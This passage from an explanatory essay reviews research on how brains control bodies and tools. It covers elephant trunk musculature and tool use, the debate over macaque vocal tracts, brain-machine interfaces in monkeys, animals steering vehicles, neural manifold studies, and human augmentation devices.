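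Longren, Eigen and colleagues scanned half the trunk of a baby Asian elephant with X-rays, traced its fascicles (bundles of muscle fibres), and estimated that the whole trunk has about 90,000. In *Elephant trunks*, a commentary on this work, Olson, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that about 85% of the fascicles are small and radial. A single human muscle contains many fascicles, so the trunk's fascicle count is not comparable with the number of muscles in the human body, which *The functional anatomy of elephant trunk whiskers* puts at 600 to 700.

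The fascicles get smaller towards the tip. In the finger at the end of the baby elephant's trunk, they averaged 10 cubic millimetres, about the size of a 2-millimetre cube. Olson and colleagues suggest that shorter muscles bend the finger by smaller amounts for a given force, which would make fine control easier. They base this on a simple mechanical model and say that nobody knows the actual mechanism.

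African and Asian elephants have different trunk tips and hold things differently. *Elephant trunk tip musculature reflects species differences in grasping behavior* (Eigen, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2025) compares the trunk tips of three adults of each species. The neuron counts in the table come from Lena Kaufmann and colleagues. Humboldt University of Berlin describes their work in *Trunk dexterity explained*.

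| | African savanna elephant | Asian elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Trunk tip | Upper and lower fingers | Upper finger and a thick lower bulb |
| Preferred grip | Pinching | Wrapping |
| Longitudinal muscle in the tip | About a third | About half |
| Radial and other crosswise muscle in the tip | About two-thirds | About half |
| Neurons in the facial nucleus | About 63,000 | About 54,000 |

The summary of Eigen and colleagues' paper gives the share of longitudinal muscle in Asian elephants as two-thirds, but their measurements come to about half. Wrapping requires the trunk to curl, which longitudinal muscles do well, while pinching requires the fingers to extend. With only three animals per species, the team did not test the differences statistically.

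The facial nucleus is a group of motor neurons in the brainstem that drives the muscles of the face, ears and trunk. Humans have only about 8,000 to 9,000 of these neurons, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *What an elephant’s brain reveals about its trunk*. African elephants probably have more than Asian elephants partly because their ears are larger. They also have prominent clusters of neurons for their two trunk fingers, while the part of the nucleus for the Asian elephant's fingertip is less prominent.

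This anatomical evidence directly supports the match explanation, because even two closely related species have nervous systems that fit their different trunks. But genes don't have to specify the whole fit. In vertebrate embryos, many motor neurons die if they find no muscle to connect to, so a growing body helps shape the nervous system that will control it.

The trunk and the hand also differ in how nerves connect to muscle. More than a thousand motor neurons control the few independent muscles in a primate hand, so each muscle has many neurons. Olson and colleagues estimate that the trunk has slightly fewer motor neurons than fascicles. To control a trunk, a human brain used to adjusting the pull of a few large muscles would have to work with thousands of tiny ones.

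Touch is as important to the trunk as muscle. *Trigeminal ganglion and sensory nerves suggest tactile specialization of elephants* (Purkart, Tuff and colleagues, 2022) reports that the nerve carrying touch from the trunk has about 400,000 fibres and is thicker than the nerves for sight or hearing. Sensitive whiskers cover the trunk tip in zoo elephants, but *Trunk Tip Wear in Wild African Savanna Elephants* shows that they are mostly worn away in wild African elephants. Wild elephants evidently manage without most of them, so anatomists who study zoo animals may overestimate how much the whiskers matter.

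### How an elephant keeps the trunk under control

An elephant's brain could hardly move the trunk if it had to command each of 90,000 fascicles separately at every moment. Paule Dagenais, Michel Milinkovitch and colleagues studied how the brain simplifies the task. They put reflective markers along the trunks of two bulls in South Africa and filmed them with infrared cameras as they picked up objects of different shapes, sizes and weights.

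*The body-language of the elephant trunk*, Dagenais and Milinkovitch's (2021) account of their own work, describes about 20 basic movements that the bulls combined in different ways. To carry an object, for example, a bull started a bend at the tip and let it travel up the trunk. To reach for something in front of him, he lengthened some sections of the trunk and shortened others. For a target to the side, he stiffened parts of the trunk so that it moved as if it had an elbow and a wrist.

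Twenty movements can still produce a great variety of behaviour. If an elephant could perform any three of them in any order, with repeats, it would have 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 sequences. Some would be useless, but the elephant could also vary the speed and size of each movement. The figure of 20 comes from two elephants handling objects, so using a hose or wrestling might add more movements.

*Elephants evolved strategies reducing the biomechanical complexity of their trunk* (2021), the paper that reports the filming, also found that the tip of the trunk slows down on sharper curves according to a power law, much as a person's hand does when drawing. In human drawing, speed is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the cube root of the curvature, so the hand moves half as fast where the path bends eight times as sharply. The trunk and the hand may follow similar rules because elephant and human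 brains plan movements in a similar way, or because smooth movement has this property in almost any limb. If the brains do plan alike, a human brain might already have part of what it needs to use a trunk.

It's unclear how much of the simplification comes from the brain. The arrangement of muscle and connective tissue makes some bends easier than others, and nerve circuits below the cortex might activate groups of muscles together. A new brain connected to the trunk would benefit from the same anatomy but would have to learn, or already have, whatever the old brain contributed.

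Computer modelling suggests that the mechanics of controlling the trunk may be simpler than the number of muscles implies. In *Stereotypical force patterns of the elephant trunk in planar reaching movements*, Agabiti, Donato and colleagues (2026) used simple linear formulas to convert the desired bend and length of each trunk segment into forces. Their model reproduced reaches recorded from one African bull with errors of less than 8% at the tip. All the reaches stayed in a flat plane, and the forces were calculated by the model, not measured in the bull's muscles.

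Another model, described by the science writer Philip Ball, can move the trunk into many three-dimensional positions with only three actuators. The biomechanics researcher David Hu asks why the trunk then needs so many other muscles. Part of the answer may be that moving the tip to a position is much easier than lifting a log there or picking a blade of grass. A human might therefore learn to wave a trunk around fairly soon but still take years to learn to feed with it.

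An elephant can adapt its control of its trunk when the trunk is damaged. Chova, one of the two filmed bulls, had lost the fingers at the tip of his trunk and had developed other ways of grasping, much as the capuchins found grips that worked with their awkward thumbs. He still had most of his trunk, however, so his case does not show that elephants could learn to control an unfamiliar actuator.

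### Hoses and sticks

Lea Urban and colleagues studied how three female Asian elephants at Berlin Zoo used water hoses. Mary was by far the most skilled. Scimex's *A Berlin Zoo elephant loves to use a hose to shower* reports that she usually held the hose just behind its end and used it as a stiff shower head. To wash her back, she held it further along and swung it over her body like a lasso. When the researchers gave her a larger, heavier hose, she mostly showered with her trunk instead.

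Mary changed her grip to suit the part of her body she was washing and stopped using the hose when it no longer helped, which is good evidence of skilled control. But a hose is long, flexible and full of water, much like a trunk when an elephant drinks, and Kaufmann suggests that elephants may understand hoses partly for this reason. If so, a hose suits an elephant as a violin suits a human arm, and Mary's skill is weaker evidence of how well she would use an unfamiliar kind of tool.

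A younger elephant, Anchali, sometimes lifted and kinked the hose while Mary was showering, then squeezed the kink to interrupt the water. She later also stopped the water by putting her trunk on the hose and lowering her weight onto it. Keepers had trained the elephants not to step on hoses, so this may have been a way round the rule. Michael Brecht, one of the researchers, became fairly convinced that Anchali was sabotaging the shower. The evidence that she meant to do so is weaker than the evidence that she could stop the water. When the researchers provided several hoses, it wasn't clear that she chose the one Mary was using, according to Gizmodo's *Impossibly Adorable Footage Shows an Elephant Turning a Hose Into a DIY*.

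Elephants do much worse when they need a stick to get food. In *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, Foerder, Galloway and colleagues (2011) put fruit beyond the bars of an enclosure at the National Zoo in Washington and gave three Asian elephants bamboo sticks. The elephants scratched themselves with the sticks, hit the walls and tried to pry the doors open, but none reached for the fruit with a stick.

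The researchers then hung fruit from a cable outdoors, too high to reach. They again provided sticks, as well as a tub for the two adult females to stand on and a plastic cube for Kandula, a seven-year-old male. The females reached for the fruit but never moved the tub or used a stick in 28 sessions. Kandula also failed for six sessions. In the seventh, he walked away, came back a minute later, rolled the cube under the fruit and stood on it with his front feet.

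He did nothing more with the cube that day, but in the next session he used it nine times, including once to look inside a toy on a tree and once to reach some blossoms at the edge of the yard. Later he fetched it from behind a wall. When the researchers took it away, he used a tractor tyre and then a large ball. He also stacked two wooden blocks, but his trunk was still a few inches short of the food.

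Foerder and colleagues describe this as insight because Kandula solved the problem without visible trial and error. But he already knew the cube as a toy, keepers had trained him to stand on a tub, and in the first session he had rolled the cube to a wall and briefly stood on it. He still had to combine these actions to reach the food. His later success with other objects makes luck an unlikely explanation for everything he did, even if the first solution was not a flash of insight.

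Foerder and colleagues attribute the failures with sticks to the fact that an elephant uses its trunk to smell and feel for food as well as to hold things. When it grips a stick, the tip curls back and may close, so the elephant loses much of the information it needs to find the fruit. Moving a cube avoids this problem because the trunk is free again by the time the elephant reaches up. The explanation also fits how elephants usually use tools, which is mostly to care for their skin. An extensive review cited in the paper found only one case of an elephant getting food with a tool held in its trunk.

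But this can't explain why the two females ignored the tub, which would have left their trunks as free as the cube left Kandula's. One of them, his mother Shanthi, had several times moved objects to stand on when she was young, so she may have forgotten how, or not wanted the fruit enough. One success among three elephants is therefore weak evidence about what most elephants can do.

### Pulling together and copying speech

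Foerder and colleagues list an understanding of cooperation among the abilities earlier experiments had found in elephants. In the best-known test, two elephants had to pull opposite ends of a rope at the same time to bring food within reach. If only one pulled, the rope slid out. The elephants learned to wait for a partner before pulling. The task requires little dexterity, but the elephant must hold back an easy movement until the right moment.

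Koshik, an Asian elephant in South Korea, imitates Korean words by putting his trunk in his mouth, which changes the shape of the space where the sound resonates. *Vocal Creativity in Elephant Sound Production* lists no other Asian elephant that copies human words. *A taxonomy for vocal learning* argues that copying speech well enough for native speakers to understand is especially strong evidence of vocal learning, because the animal can't simply be choosing the closest match among its normal calls.

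Koshik found a new use for an actuator, his trunk. He had to learn how moving it would change a sound, which has little to do with picking up food. However, the trunk is already part of an elephant's vocal tract and helps to shape its ordinary calls, according to *Sound Visualization Demonstrates Velopharyngeal Coupling and Complex Spectral Variability in Asian Elephants*. Asian elephants also squeak by buzzing their lips, and *A novel theory of Asian elephant high-frequency squeak production* suggests that they partly learn this from others. Koshik therefore extended a system that elephants already control flexibly, which is impressive but easier than learning to control one from scratch.

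### Three readings of why elephants don't build

Elephants may be limited by having too few neurons in the cortex. They have far fewer than humans and about as many as chimpanzees, which would explain why their cleverest behaviour looks more like a chimpanzee's than a person's. A century ago, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler tested chimpanzees that moved boxes to reach bananas, and Kandula's solution closely resembles theirs.

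A related suggestion is that the elephant's cortex is slow, because its neurons are large and far apart and signals may have further to travel. Foerder and colleagues reply that later work found a more complex cell structure, which might help elephants to combine information. Neither argument is strong without a measurement of how quickly elephants solve problems. Slow signals would in any case be a bigger handicap for catching a falling object than for planning a shelter, where an extra second hardly matters.

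According to the second reading, the trunk is the limitation. An elephant has only one, while many crafts need one hand to hold the work steady and another to shape it. An elephant can hold something down with a foot, but it has no second set of fingers for a task like tying a knot. The trunk's tip is also fairly weak for such a large animal. In *Maximum trunk tip force assessment related to trunk position*, Costes, Delapré and colleagues (2024) measured a maximum pinch of 86.4 newtons in five captive African females, enough to hold up about 9 kilograms. The whole trunk, though, can lift more than 250 kilograms.

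These limits probably rule out some crafts, but they don't explain why elephants build so little. Making a windbreak from logs doesn't require a precise pinch, and two elephants that can coordinate to pull a rope could in principle hold and place a log together. People with the use of only one hand still cook and repair things, though with tools and methods that others have developed.

Loss of smell and touch explains particular failures, such as those with sticks, better than it explains the whole pattern. Sight may be a poor replacement for these senses. In *Visual Cues Given by Humans Are Not Sufficient for Asian Elephants*, seven elephants in Thailand couldn't use a person's pointing or body direction to choose the bucket with food in it. They may have paid little attention to what they saw, or not understood what the person meant. To test the smell explanation, researchers could give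 elephants a reaching tool that straps to the trunk and leaves the tip open. If the elephants then began to rake in food, the main problem with sticks would have been the need to grip them with the trunk tip.

The third reading is that elephants have little reason to build things and have accumulated little of the culture that building draws on. An adult elephant can eat grass and bark, push over trees and frighten off most predators, so a shelter or a spear would not help it much. Shulman's argument about the benefits of intelligence implies that evolution would then have favoured inventiveness less strongly in elephants than in our ancestors.

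Elephants seem to lack a culture in which each generation improves on the techniques of the last. Lack of company can't be the reason, because elephants live in families and communicate a good deal. *Elephants as an animal model for self-domestication* notes, for example, that elephants in Kenya have different alarm calls for humans and for bees.

Working elephants give a partial test of whether contact with human culture would make up for this. People in Asia have used elephants for logging for thousands of years, and in Thailand training often begins at two or three years old. A working elephant may spend ten hours a day with its keeper and keep working past the age of 60. This is far more human contact than Gua had with the Kelloggs, yet elephants haven't learned to build things from it. But the test is weaker than this much contact suggests, because keepers teach elephants to haul logs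 on command and have no reason to teach them to design anything.

These explanations aren't mutually exclusive. The cortical one seems the most useful for explaining the gap with humans because it also applies to chimpanzees, which have two hands and still don't build much, but the evidence for it comes from very few species. A larger version of the lever test used with chimpanzees and children could distinguish between the explanations better, as long as elephants could work each lever with one trunk and clearly wanted the reward. If they still got stuck after two or three steps, neither the trunk nor a lack of need would explain the failure well.

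### A human brain with a trunk

No experiment shows how well a human brain could control an elephant's trunk, because nobody has connected the two. The evidence from elephants can only suggest where a human would have trouble.

How well a human brain could control an elephant's trunk would depend on where it was connected. If the transplant included the human brainstem, it would supply only about a sixth as many facial motor neurons as an Asian elephant has, and the trunk would probably be clumsy however intelligent the human was. If the human brain instead sent commands to the elephant's brainstem, it could use the elephant's motor neurons and any circuits there that help to group muscles together, but it would still lack the elephant's enormous cerebellum.

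The human brain already controls a boneless organ, the tongue, quickly and precisely enough for speech. But people practise with the tongue from birth, and it is much smaller than a trunk and has no finger-like projections at its tip. Elephant calves are clumsy with their trunks for months, so a trial of a human brain with a trunk would need to last at least that long.

If a person found more uses for a trunk than an elephant does, the advantage might come mostly from culture. A fair comparison of direct control would require both to pick up the same object after the same number of years of practice.

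## Experiments that separate brain from body in animals

Researchers have come close to filling some of the missing cells in the brain-by-body table, though not the one for a human brain controlling an elephant's trunk. Some have modelled what an animal's body could do with a better controller. Others have connected an animal's brain to a machine or given the animal a vehicle to steer.

### A macaque's vocal tract

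Talking is a task of operating the body. The lungs push air through the larynx, where the vocal folds vibrate, and the tongue, lips and jaw change the shape of the vocal tract, the airway from the larynx to the lips. Monkeys have all these parts but don't talk, and textbooks have often attributed this to the shape of their vocal tracts. This explanation became popular after 1969, when Philip Lieberman and his colleagues made a plaster cast of a dead monkey's vocal tract and calculated that monkeys could make only a small range of vowels.

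In *Monkey vocal tracts are speech-ready* (2016), Fitch, de Boer and colleagues used X-ray video of living macaques. According to The New York Times (2016), they filmed three rhesus macaques as they cooed, grunted, smacked their lips and ate. They then traced the airway in 99 still frames, built a three-dimensional computer model of each shape and worked out what sound it would produce.

A vowel depends on the airway's resonant frequencies, or formants. A straight tube of length L, closed at one end, has its nth formant at

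(2n − 1) × c / 4L

where c is the speed of sound. If c is 350 metres per second, a 17.5-centimetre tube, about as long as a man's vocal tract, has its first two formants at 500 and 1,500 hertz. This gives roughly the vowel at the start of "about". Narrowing one part of the tube and widening another moves the formants by different amounts, and listeners tell vowels apart mainly by the first two.

The macaques' airways could produce a range of formants eight times as large as the 1969 estimate. From this range, the team chose five vowels as distinct as possible, because five is the most common number of vowels in human languages. These resemble the vowels in "bit", "bet", "bat", "but" and "bought", and human listeners could usually tell them apart. The team also synthesised a macaque version of a person saying "Will you marry me?"

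This sentence is an attempt to simulate a human brain in a monkey's body. A person supplied the pattern of speech, and the model limited it to sounds that a macaque's airway can make. But a computer can switch between airway shapes at any speed, while a real macaque would have to move its tongue. The tongues of chimpanzees and baboons are flat and move mostly forwards and backwards. If a macaque's tongue is similar, it might be too slow for ordinary speech even with a human brain in control.

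Lieberman (2017), in *Comment on “Monkey vocal tracts are speech-ready”*, objected that the macaque model still could not produce the vowels in "see", "do" and "ma", which nearly all languages use. Humans can produce them because an adult's tongue lies half in the mouth and half in the throat, with a right angle between the halves, so it can narrow one part of the airway while widening the other. Small errors in tongue position hardly affect these vowels, and listeners recognise them easily. In a 1952 experiment, listeners misheard the vowel in "see" only twice in more than 10,000 trials with 76 speakers, but they misheard the vowels a monkey could make hundreds of times. Lieberman also says the human arrangement makes it easy to choke on food, so it presumably brought some benefit, and clearer speech is a good candidate.

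Fitch, de Boer and colleagues reply in *Response to Lieberman on “Monkey vocal tracts are speech-ready”* (2017) that they used only vocal tract shapes they had seen macaques make, so a vowel missing from the model may still be possible. One of the model's vowels is also close to the one in "ma". Lieberman thinks the vowel in "see" helps a listener judge the length of a speaker's vocal tract, which matters because a shorter tract raises every formant. Fitch and colleagues answer that the third and higher formants provide the same information in any vowel.

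Despite their dispute, Lieberman and Fitch agree that a monkey with a human brain could talk. Lieberman thinks its speech would be indistinct, while Fitch told Science News, in *Monkeys have vocal tools, but not brains, to talk like humans*, that it would be "no worse than a foreign accent". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a person scores 100 for speech and a macaque scores 0. Lieberman might give a human brain with a macaque's vocal tract 50, and Fitch might give it 90. A macaque's brain with a human vocal tract would presumably still score 0. On either view, a human vocal tract improves speech only if the brain can control it, by 50 points for Lieberman and 10 for Fitch.

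Both scores are still uncertain because the study didn't test consonants. Anna Barney, a speech scientist, told The New York Times that monkeys are "vowel-ready, not speech-ready", though she otherwise found the work persuasive.

### Why the larynx is harder to control than the hand

Even if monkeys can't talk because of their brains, the cause may not be a lack of intelligence. Fitch told Connecticut Public (2016) that monkeys have no direct connections from the brain to the neurons that control the larynx and tongue. They also lack important connections between the parts of the cortex for hearing and for movement, which makes it hard to copy a sound. The first gap resembles one in hand control, since whether a primate can move its fingers one at a time also depends on direct connections from the cortex.

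Koda, Kunieda and Nishimura (2018), in *From hand to mouth*, compared two actuators controlled by the same brain, the hand and the voice. Japanese macaques quickly learned to touch a screen when a signal appeared, and they could still do it when the signal came at an unexpected time. They took longer to learn to call in response to a signal, and even after extensive training they had trouble calling when the signal came early.

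*Neurons Controlling Voluntary Vocalization in the Macaque Ventral Premotor Cortex* trained two macaques to call for a reward. Both began to make the mouth movements of a call without sound, as if they could control the mouth but not always the larynx.

These monkeys responded well with a hand, so they had evidently learned that a signal meant they should respond. Their difficulty was specific to one actuator, the larynx. The match explanation accounts for this more easily than general cognitive capacity does, because a macaque's cortex is much better connected to its hand than to its larynx.

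### Chimpanzees that said "mama"

Chimpanzees may have more control over their voices than macaques do. In *Chimpanzee utterances refute purported missing links for novel vocalizations and syllabic speech*, Ekström, Gannon and colleagues (2024) analysed old footage of two chimpanzees saying "mama". Johnny, who lived at a sanctuary in Florida, appears in a home video, and Renata appears in a 1962 newsreel about a "talking chimp" in Italy. Each left four usable recordings. Wild chimpanzees have no known call like "mama", so the two had probably learned it.

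In the recordings of the two chimpanzees, Renata closed her lips completely for each "m", but Johnny sometimes left his slightly open, so the word came out more like "wama". Both used their voices while moving their jaws and lips, which some researchers had thought apes could not do.

The team then mixed one recording of each chimpanzee with recordings of Spanish speakers who had Parkinson's disease, and played them to 61 people. The listeners, who believed that all the speakers were people with speech disorders, wrote down what they heard.

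| Listeners who wrote "m" | Johnny, first consonant | Johnny, second consonant | Renata, first consonant | Renata, second consonant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of usable answers | 57% | 86% | 81% | 75% |
| Share of all 61 listeners | 52% | 79% | 48% | 44% |

The rows differ most for Renata because about 40% of listeners gave answers that the team first excluded. Many had written three or four syllables, such as "kuma-mao", apparently because they heard a burst of noise before the word as part of it. When the team counted only the last two syllables of those answers, the shares of all listeners who wrote "m" rose to 74% and 67%. That is good agreement for noisy recordings. By comparison, listeners agreed on only 21% of the consonants produced by Koshik, the elephant that copies Korean words.

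Ekström and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees have the neural building blocks for speech. A later review, *Investigating the role of the left inferior frontal gyrus in language evolution*, goes further and claims that great apes have the vocal control that language production requires. This word is too little evidence for that conclusion. An "m" followed by a neutral vowel needs the voice, lips and jaw but hardly any precise tongue movement, which is why it is among the first things babies say. According to *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins*, chimpanzees could in theory make many consonants, including "b" and "p", but only a limited range of vowels.

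The footage also doesn't show how the chimpanzees learned the word. The person who posted Johnny's video said that Johnny used it to get whatever he wanted, and Renata's handler tapped her chin as a cue, so both probably learned it for rewards. Two successes are enough to show that a chimpanzee can learn a new voiced sound, but not how much training it takes or how many sounds a chimpanzee could learn.

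### Monkeys with robot arms

A brain-machine interface avoids the problem of missing connections by adding an artificial one. Electrodes record the activity of neurons, and a program called a decoder turns that activity into movement. A simple decoder multiplies each neuron's firing rate by a weight and adds up the results:

speed = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here r₁ is the first neuron's firing rate and w₁ is its weight. A decoder that moves a cursor around a screen uses two such sums, one for left and right and one for up and down.

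*Cortical Modulations Increase in Early Sessions with Brain-Machine Interface* describes a common way to choose a decoder's weights. Two macaques moved a cursor with a hand-held pole while a computer recorded 100 to 300 of their neurons and found the weights that best predicted the cursor's speed. The decoder then controlled the cursor in place of the pole. The monkeys kept moving their hands at first, but later, after the researchers took the pole away, they controlled the cursor with their arms still. One monkey had 10 sessions under brain control and the other had 23. This method fits the decoder to the way the monkey's brain already signals a reach, before the monkey learns anything about the decoder.

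In *Learning to Control a Brain–Machine Interface for Reaching and Grasping by Primates*, Carmena, Lebedev and colleagues (2003) trained two monkeys to reach for and grasp virtual objects using a robot arm. The monkeys controlled the arm's position in two directions and the strength of its grip. They watched the results on a screen and succeeded even when their own arms did not move. Activity in several areas of the cortex reorganised as they learned.

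In 2008, Meel Velliste, Andrew Schwartz and colleagues reported that two macaques had fed themselves with a robot arm. The monkeys used it to reach for marshmallows and pieces of fruit while their own arms were restrained, according to *Monkey's brain controls robot arm* (BBC News). They got the food and ate it about 61% of the time, which was less than Schwartz had hoped, he told Scientific American in *Monkey Think, Monkey Do*.

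The monkeys controlled the hand's speed in each of three dimensions and how far the gripper opened. The computer updated the commands every 30 milliseconds, added up the speeds to find where the hand should be, and calculated the four joint angles that would put it there, so the monkeys never had to work out which joint to bend. An arm with four joint angles can reach the same point with its elbow high or low, so the engineers also set a rule for the elbow's height.

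The monkeys' task was also easier than the phrase "robot arm" suggests, because the arm had joints like a human's and was controlled by signals from brain areas that normally control a real arm. National Geographic's *Monkey see, monkey control prosthetic arm with thoughts* reports that one monkey made small movements with its restrained right hand while controlling the robot arm. Velliste doubts that these movements helped, since the electrodes were in the half of the brain that controls the left arm.

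Monkeys can also learn to use a brain-machine interface long after losing an arm. In *Changes in cortical network connectivity with long-term brain-machine interface exposure*, three such monkeys controlled how fast a robot reached and how fast it closed its hand. All three improved with practice but remained slow, with median times of about 20 seconds or more per success. One monkey's median time fell from about 370 seconds to 60 in one experiment, and from 250 to 20 in another. The second monkey improved from about 110 seconds to 40, and the third from 30 to 21. For the second monkey, the researchers recorded from the side of the brain that controlled its remaining arm.

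In *Rhesus monkeys learn to control a directional-key inspired brain machine interface*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) place brain-machine interfaces on a scale. At one end, engineers fit a complex decoder to signals the brain already produces. At the other, they use a simple decoder, and the animal learns to control it through feedback. Experiments of the second kind are better evidence of what a brain can learn.

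*Neuronal Activity Distributed in Multiple Cortical Areas during Voluntary Control* tested a decoder that assigned each neural unit (a signal from one or a few neurons) to push a cursor up, down, left or right, regardless of the direction the unit had favoured when the monkey used a joystick. Two macaques worked with four units at a time under eight such assignments. On average, the units came to favour their assigned directions and responded more strongly. The monkeys rarely compensated with the simpler strategy of aiming away from the target. This suggests that a macaque can learn an arbitrary link between its neurons and a cursor, at least when only four signals are involved.

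### Rats, goldfish and pigs at the controls

Animals can learn to operate a machine without an implant. Kelly Lambert and colleagues at the University of Richmond taught 17 rats to drive a small car made from a plastic food container. A rat stood on a metal plate and touched one of three copper bars, which completed a circuit and made the car go left, right or straight ahead. The researchers first rewarded the rats for getting into the car, then for touching a bar and finally for driving to a piece of cereal. Rats raised in large cages with objects to climb on and explore drove better than rats raised in ordinary laboratory cages.

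Shachar Givon, Ronen Segev and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel put goldfish in a water tank on wheels. A camera tracked the fish from above, and when it swam close to a wall and faced outwards, the tank rolled in that direction. Over a series of half-hour sessions, six goldfish learned to drive to a coloured target on the wall of a room for food. They could reach it from new starting points and avoid targets of other colours.

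In *Acquisition of a Joystick-Operated Video Task by Pigs (Sus scrofa)*, Croney and Boysen (2021) taught four pigs to move a cursor by working a joystick with their snouts. The pigs got a reward when the cursor touched a target that lay along one, two or three sides of the screen. A pig that pushed the joystick in one of four directions at random would touch a three-sided target about 75% of the time but a one-sided target only about 25% of the time, so the one-sided targets were the real test. All four pigs beat chance on them at their first attempts.

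In *Independent Mobility Achieved through a Wireless Brain-Machine Interface*, two macaques rode and steered a robotic platform around a room, first with a three-direction joystick and then through electrodes in their motor cortex. The platform had no program to help it reach the goal.

| Animal and device | What the animal controlled | What the engineers' interface did | What the animal had to learn |
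|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque, feeding arm | Speed in three dimensions, and the gripper | Decoded neurons and set the joint angles | To adjust existing arm signals by watching the robot |
| Macaque, platform | One of three directions | Decoded neurons and drove the wheels | Which activity moves the platform which way |
| Rat, car | One of three directions | Turned a touch into steady driving | Which bar to touch, and for how long |
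| Goldfish, wheeled tank | Direction across the floor | Tracked the fish and drove the way it faced | That swimming at a wall moves the room |
| Pig, joystick | Direction across the screen | Turned a push into cursor movement | That pushing the stick moves something out of reach |

Goldfish can learn to steer a vehicle that carries their tank on land, so learning to operate a simple new actuator doesn't require a human brain, or even a mammal's. Evolution didn't prepare goldfish to drive on land, just as it didn't prepare humans to fly, so this result further weakens flying as evidence for human generality. Engineers had fitted the vehicle's controls to movements the fish already made, as they do when designing a cockpit for a pilot.

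Flying an aircraft is still much harder than driving a tank of water to a coloured board. A pilot has to manage several controls at once, predict a delayed response and recover from rare emergencies. People can also learn much of this from an instructor's explanation, while the rats needed a reward at every stage of training. The human advantage is therefore more likely to be that people can master more complicated machines, and master them faster, than that only people can control machines.

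### Neurons that fire together

Some new actuators may be hard to control because they require brain activity that the brain doesn't normally produce. Patrick Sadtler, Aaron Batista and colleagues tested this in 2014. They recorded about 90 neural units in the motor cortex of macaques moving a cursor with a brain-machine interface. The activity of 90 independent units could vary in 90 different ways, but many of these units rose and fell together, and about 10 patterns, mixed in different amounts, accounted for most of their activity.

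Neuroscientists use the term "manifold" for the set of activity patterns that a group of neurons normally produces. Suppose a group has two neurons, A and B, that always fire at the same rate. On a graph with A's rate on one axis and B's on the other, their activity always falls on a diagonal line. That line is the manifold, and the rest of the graph represents combinations of firing rates that the neurons don't produce.

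Suppose also that we measure each rate as the difference from its average, so it can be negative, and that a positive speed moves the cursor to the right.

| Decoder | Speed when A and B are both 5 | Speed when A and B are both −5 | How to move right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: A + B | 10 | −10 | Raise both |
| Changed inside the manifold: −(A + B) | −10 | 10 | Lower both |
| Changed outside the manifold: A − B | 0 | 0 | Raise A without B |

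The second decoder is confusing at first, but the monkey can already lower the firing rates of both neurons and only has to learn when to do it. With the third, the cursor doesn't move until the two neurons stop firing together. Real neurons are less tightly linked than this, so a monkey using the third decoder would have poor control of the cursor rather than none.

Sadtler and colleagues first gave each monkey a decoder that it could use easily. They then changed the decoder, either inside or outside the manifold, and watched how well the monkey recovered during the same session. Monkeys quickly learned the changes inside the manifold, but according to *Perturbing low dimensional activity manifolds in spiking neuronal networks*, learning outside it was much slower or did not happen. The cursor, the screen and the monkey were the same in both conditions, so differences in eyesight, motivation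 or understanding of the task can't easily explain the gap.

This may also explain why some unfamiliar tools are easy to use. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* notes that a single manifold might underlie several skilled wrist and hand movements. Someone who picks up a new kind of screwdriver could then reuse familiar activity patterns at different times. But a body with very different joints might require patterns the brain has never produced.

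The same algebra limits how many things a group of neurons can control at once. If 90 neurons vary in only 10 independent ways, a decoder that adds up their activity can't extract more than 10 independent commands, however many motors it drives. That is probably too few to control eight boneless arms, though it is plenty for flying an aeroplane.

However, 90 is a tiny sample of the neurons in motor cortex, and the limit may partly result from how the experiments were designed. A monkey that only has to move a cursor around a flat screen doesn't need to vary its brain activity in dozens of ways. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* raises both this possibility and the possibility that the patterns come from how neurons are connected. In the second case, new patterns would require changes to those connections, which could take time.

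### Practice over days

Monkeys can produce new patterns of neural activity, given enough time. In 2019, Emily Oby, Batista and colleagues reported that monkeys learned to use decoders outside the manifold by practising for several days while the researchers made the task harder in steps. The monkeys' motor cortex then produced activity patterns that the team had not seen before training.

Karunesh Ganguly and Jose Carmena gave two macaques a decoder with fixed weights, so any improvement over days had to come from the monkeys. *Selective modulation of cortical population dynamics during neuroprosthetic skill learning* reanalysed the first 2,250 trials and found that both monkeys reached more targets and reached them faster. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Sedwick, 2009), a summary of the original experiment, reports that the skill became stable, easy to recall and resistant to interference, like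 a well-learned movement.

These results begin to answer the question that Yudkowsky's coin example left open. A macaque's motor cortex can look like the fixed rule, which never learns, within one session, but over several days it looks more like the biased learner, whose expectations practice can overcome. If Sadtler's team had stopped after its first experiment, readers could easily have mistaken slow learning for a permanent limit.

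Even the decoders outside the manifold were an easier test than Chollet's octopus, because the monkeys only had to move a cursor in two dimensions. An octopus's body would require many new patterns of neural activity at once, and the brain might need to learn some of them before the others were useful.

It is also unclear whether human brains form new patterns faster than monkey brains do. If they do, that would be direct evidence that humans are better at learning to control unfamiliar bodies. People with paralysis already use similar implants, so researchers could in principle give people and macaques decoders that require equally large changes from their usual brain activity, and compare how many days each takes to learn them.

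## People learning to operate new limbs and machines

Monkeys need days of practice to steer a cursor with brain activity they have not produced before. People have learned to use extra thumbs, third arms and humanoid robots, sometimes within minutes, but they usually did so by reusing a movement they could already make.

*Concurrent control of natural and robotic limbs through a tactile-encoded brain-computer interface* (2026) uses the term "augmentation by transfer" for giving control of a new limb to a body part that isn't busy, such as a toe. In augmentation by extension, a device instead reads a signal that the user can vary without moving, so the rest of the body can carry on as usual. Transfer limits the normal use of the body part that takes over. For example, a user who controls a third arm with a foot pedal gains a degree of freedom at the arm but gives up the foot's normal mobility,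 as ISPR's *Roboticists want to give you the ability to control extra limbs* points out.

The two approaches also test different kinds of learning. Someone who presses a toe to bend a robotic thumb has to learn that an old movement has a new result. Someone who controls the thumb with a separate brain signal may have to learn a new command, which is closer to what a human brain would face in an octopus's body.

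### An extra thumb

The Third Thumb, designed by Dani Clode, is a 3D-printed robotic thumb that straps to the little-finger side of the right hand. The wearer controls its two degrees of freedom with their big toes. Pressing down with the right toe pulls the thumb across the palm, and pressing with the left pulls it up towards the fingers.

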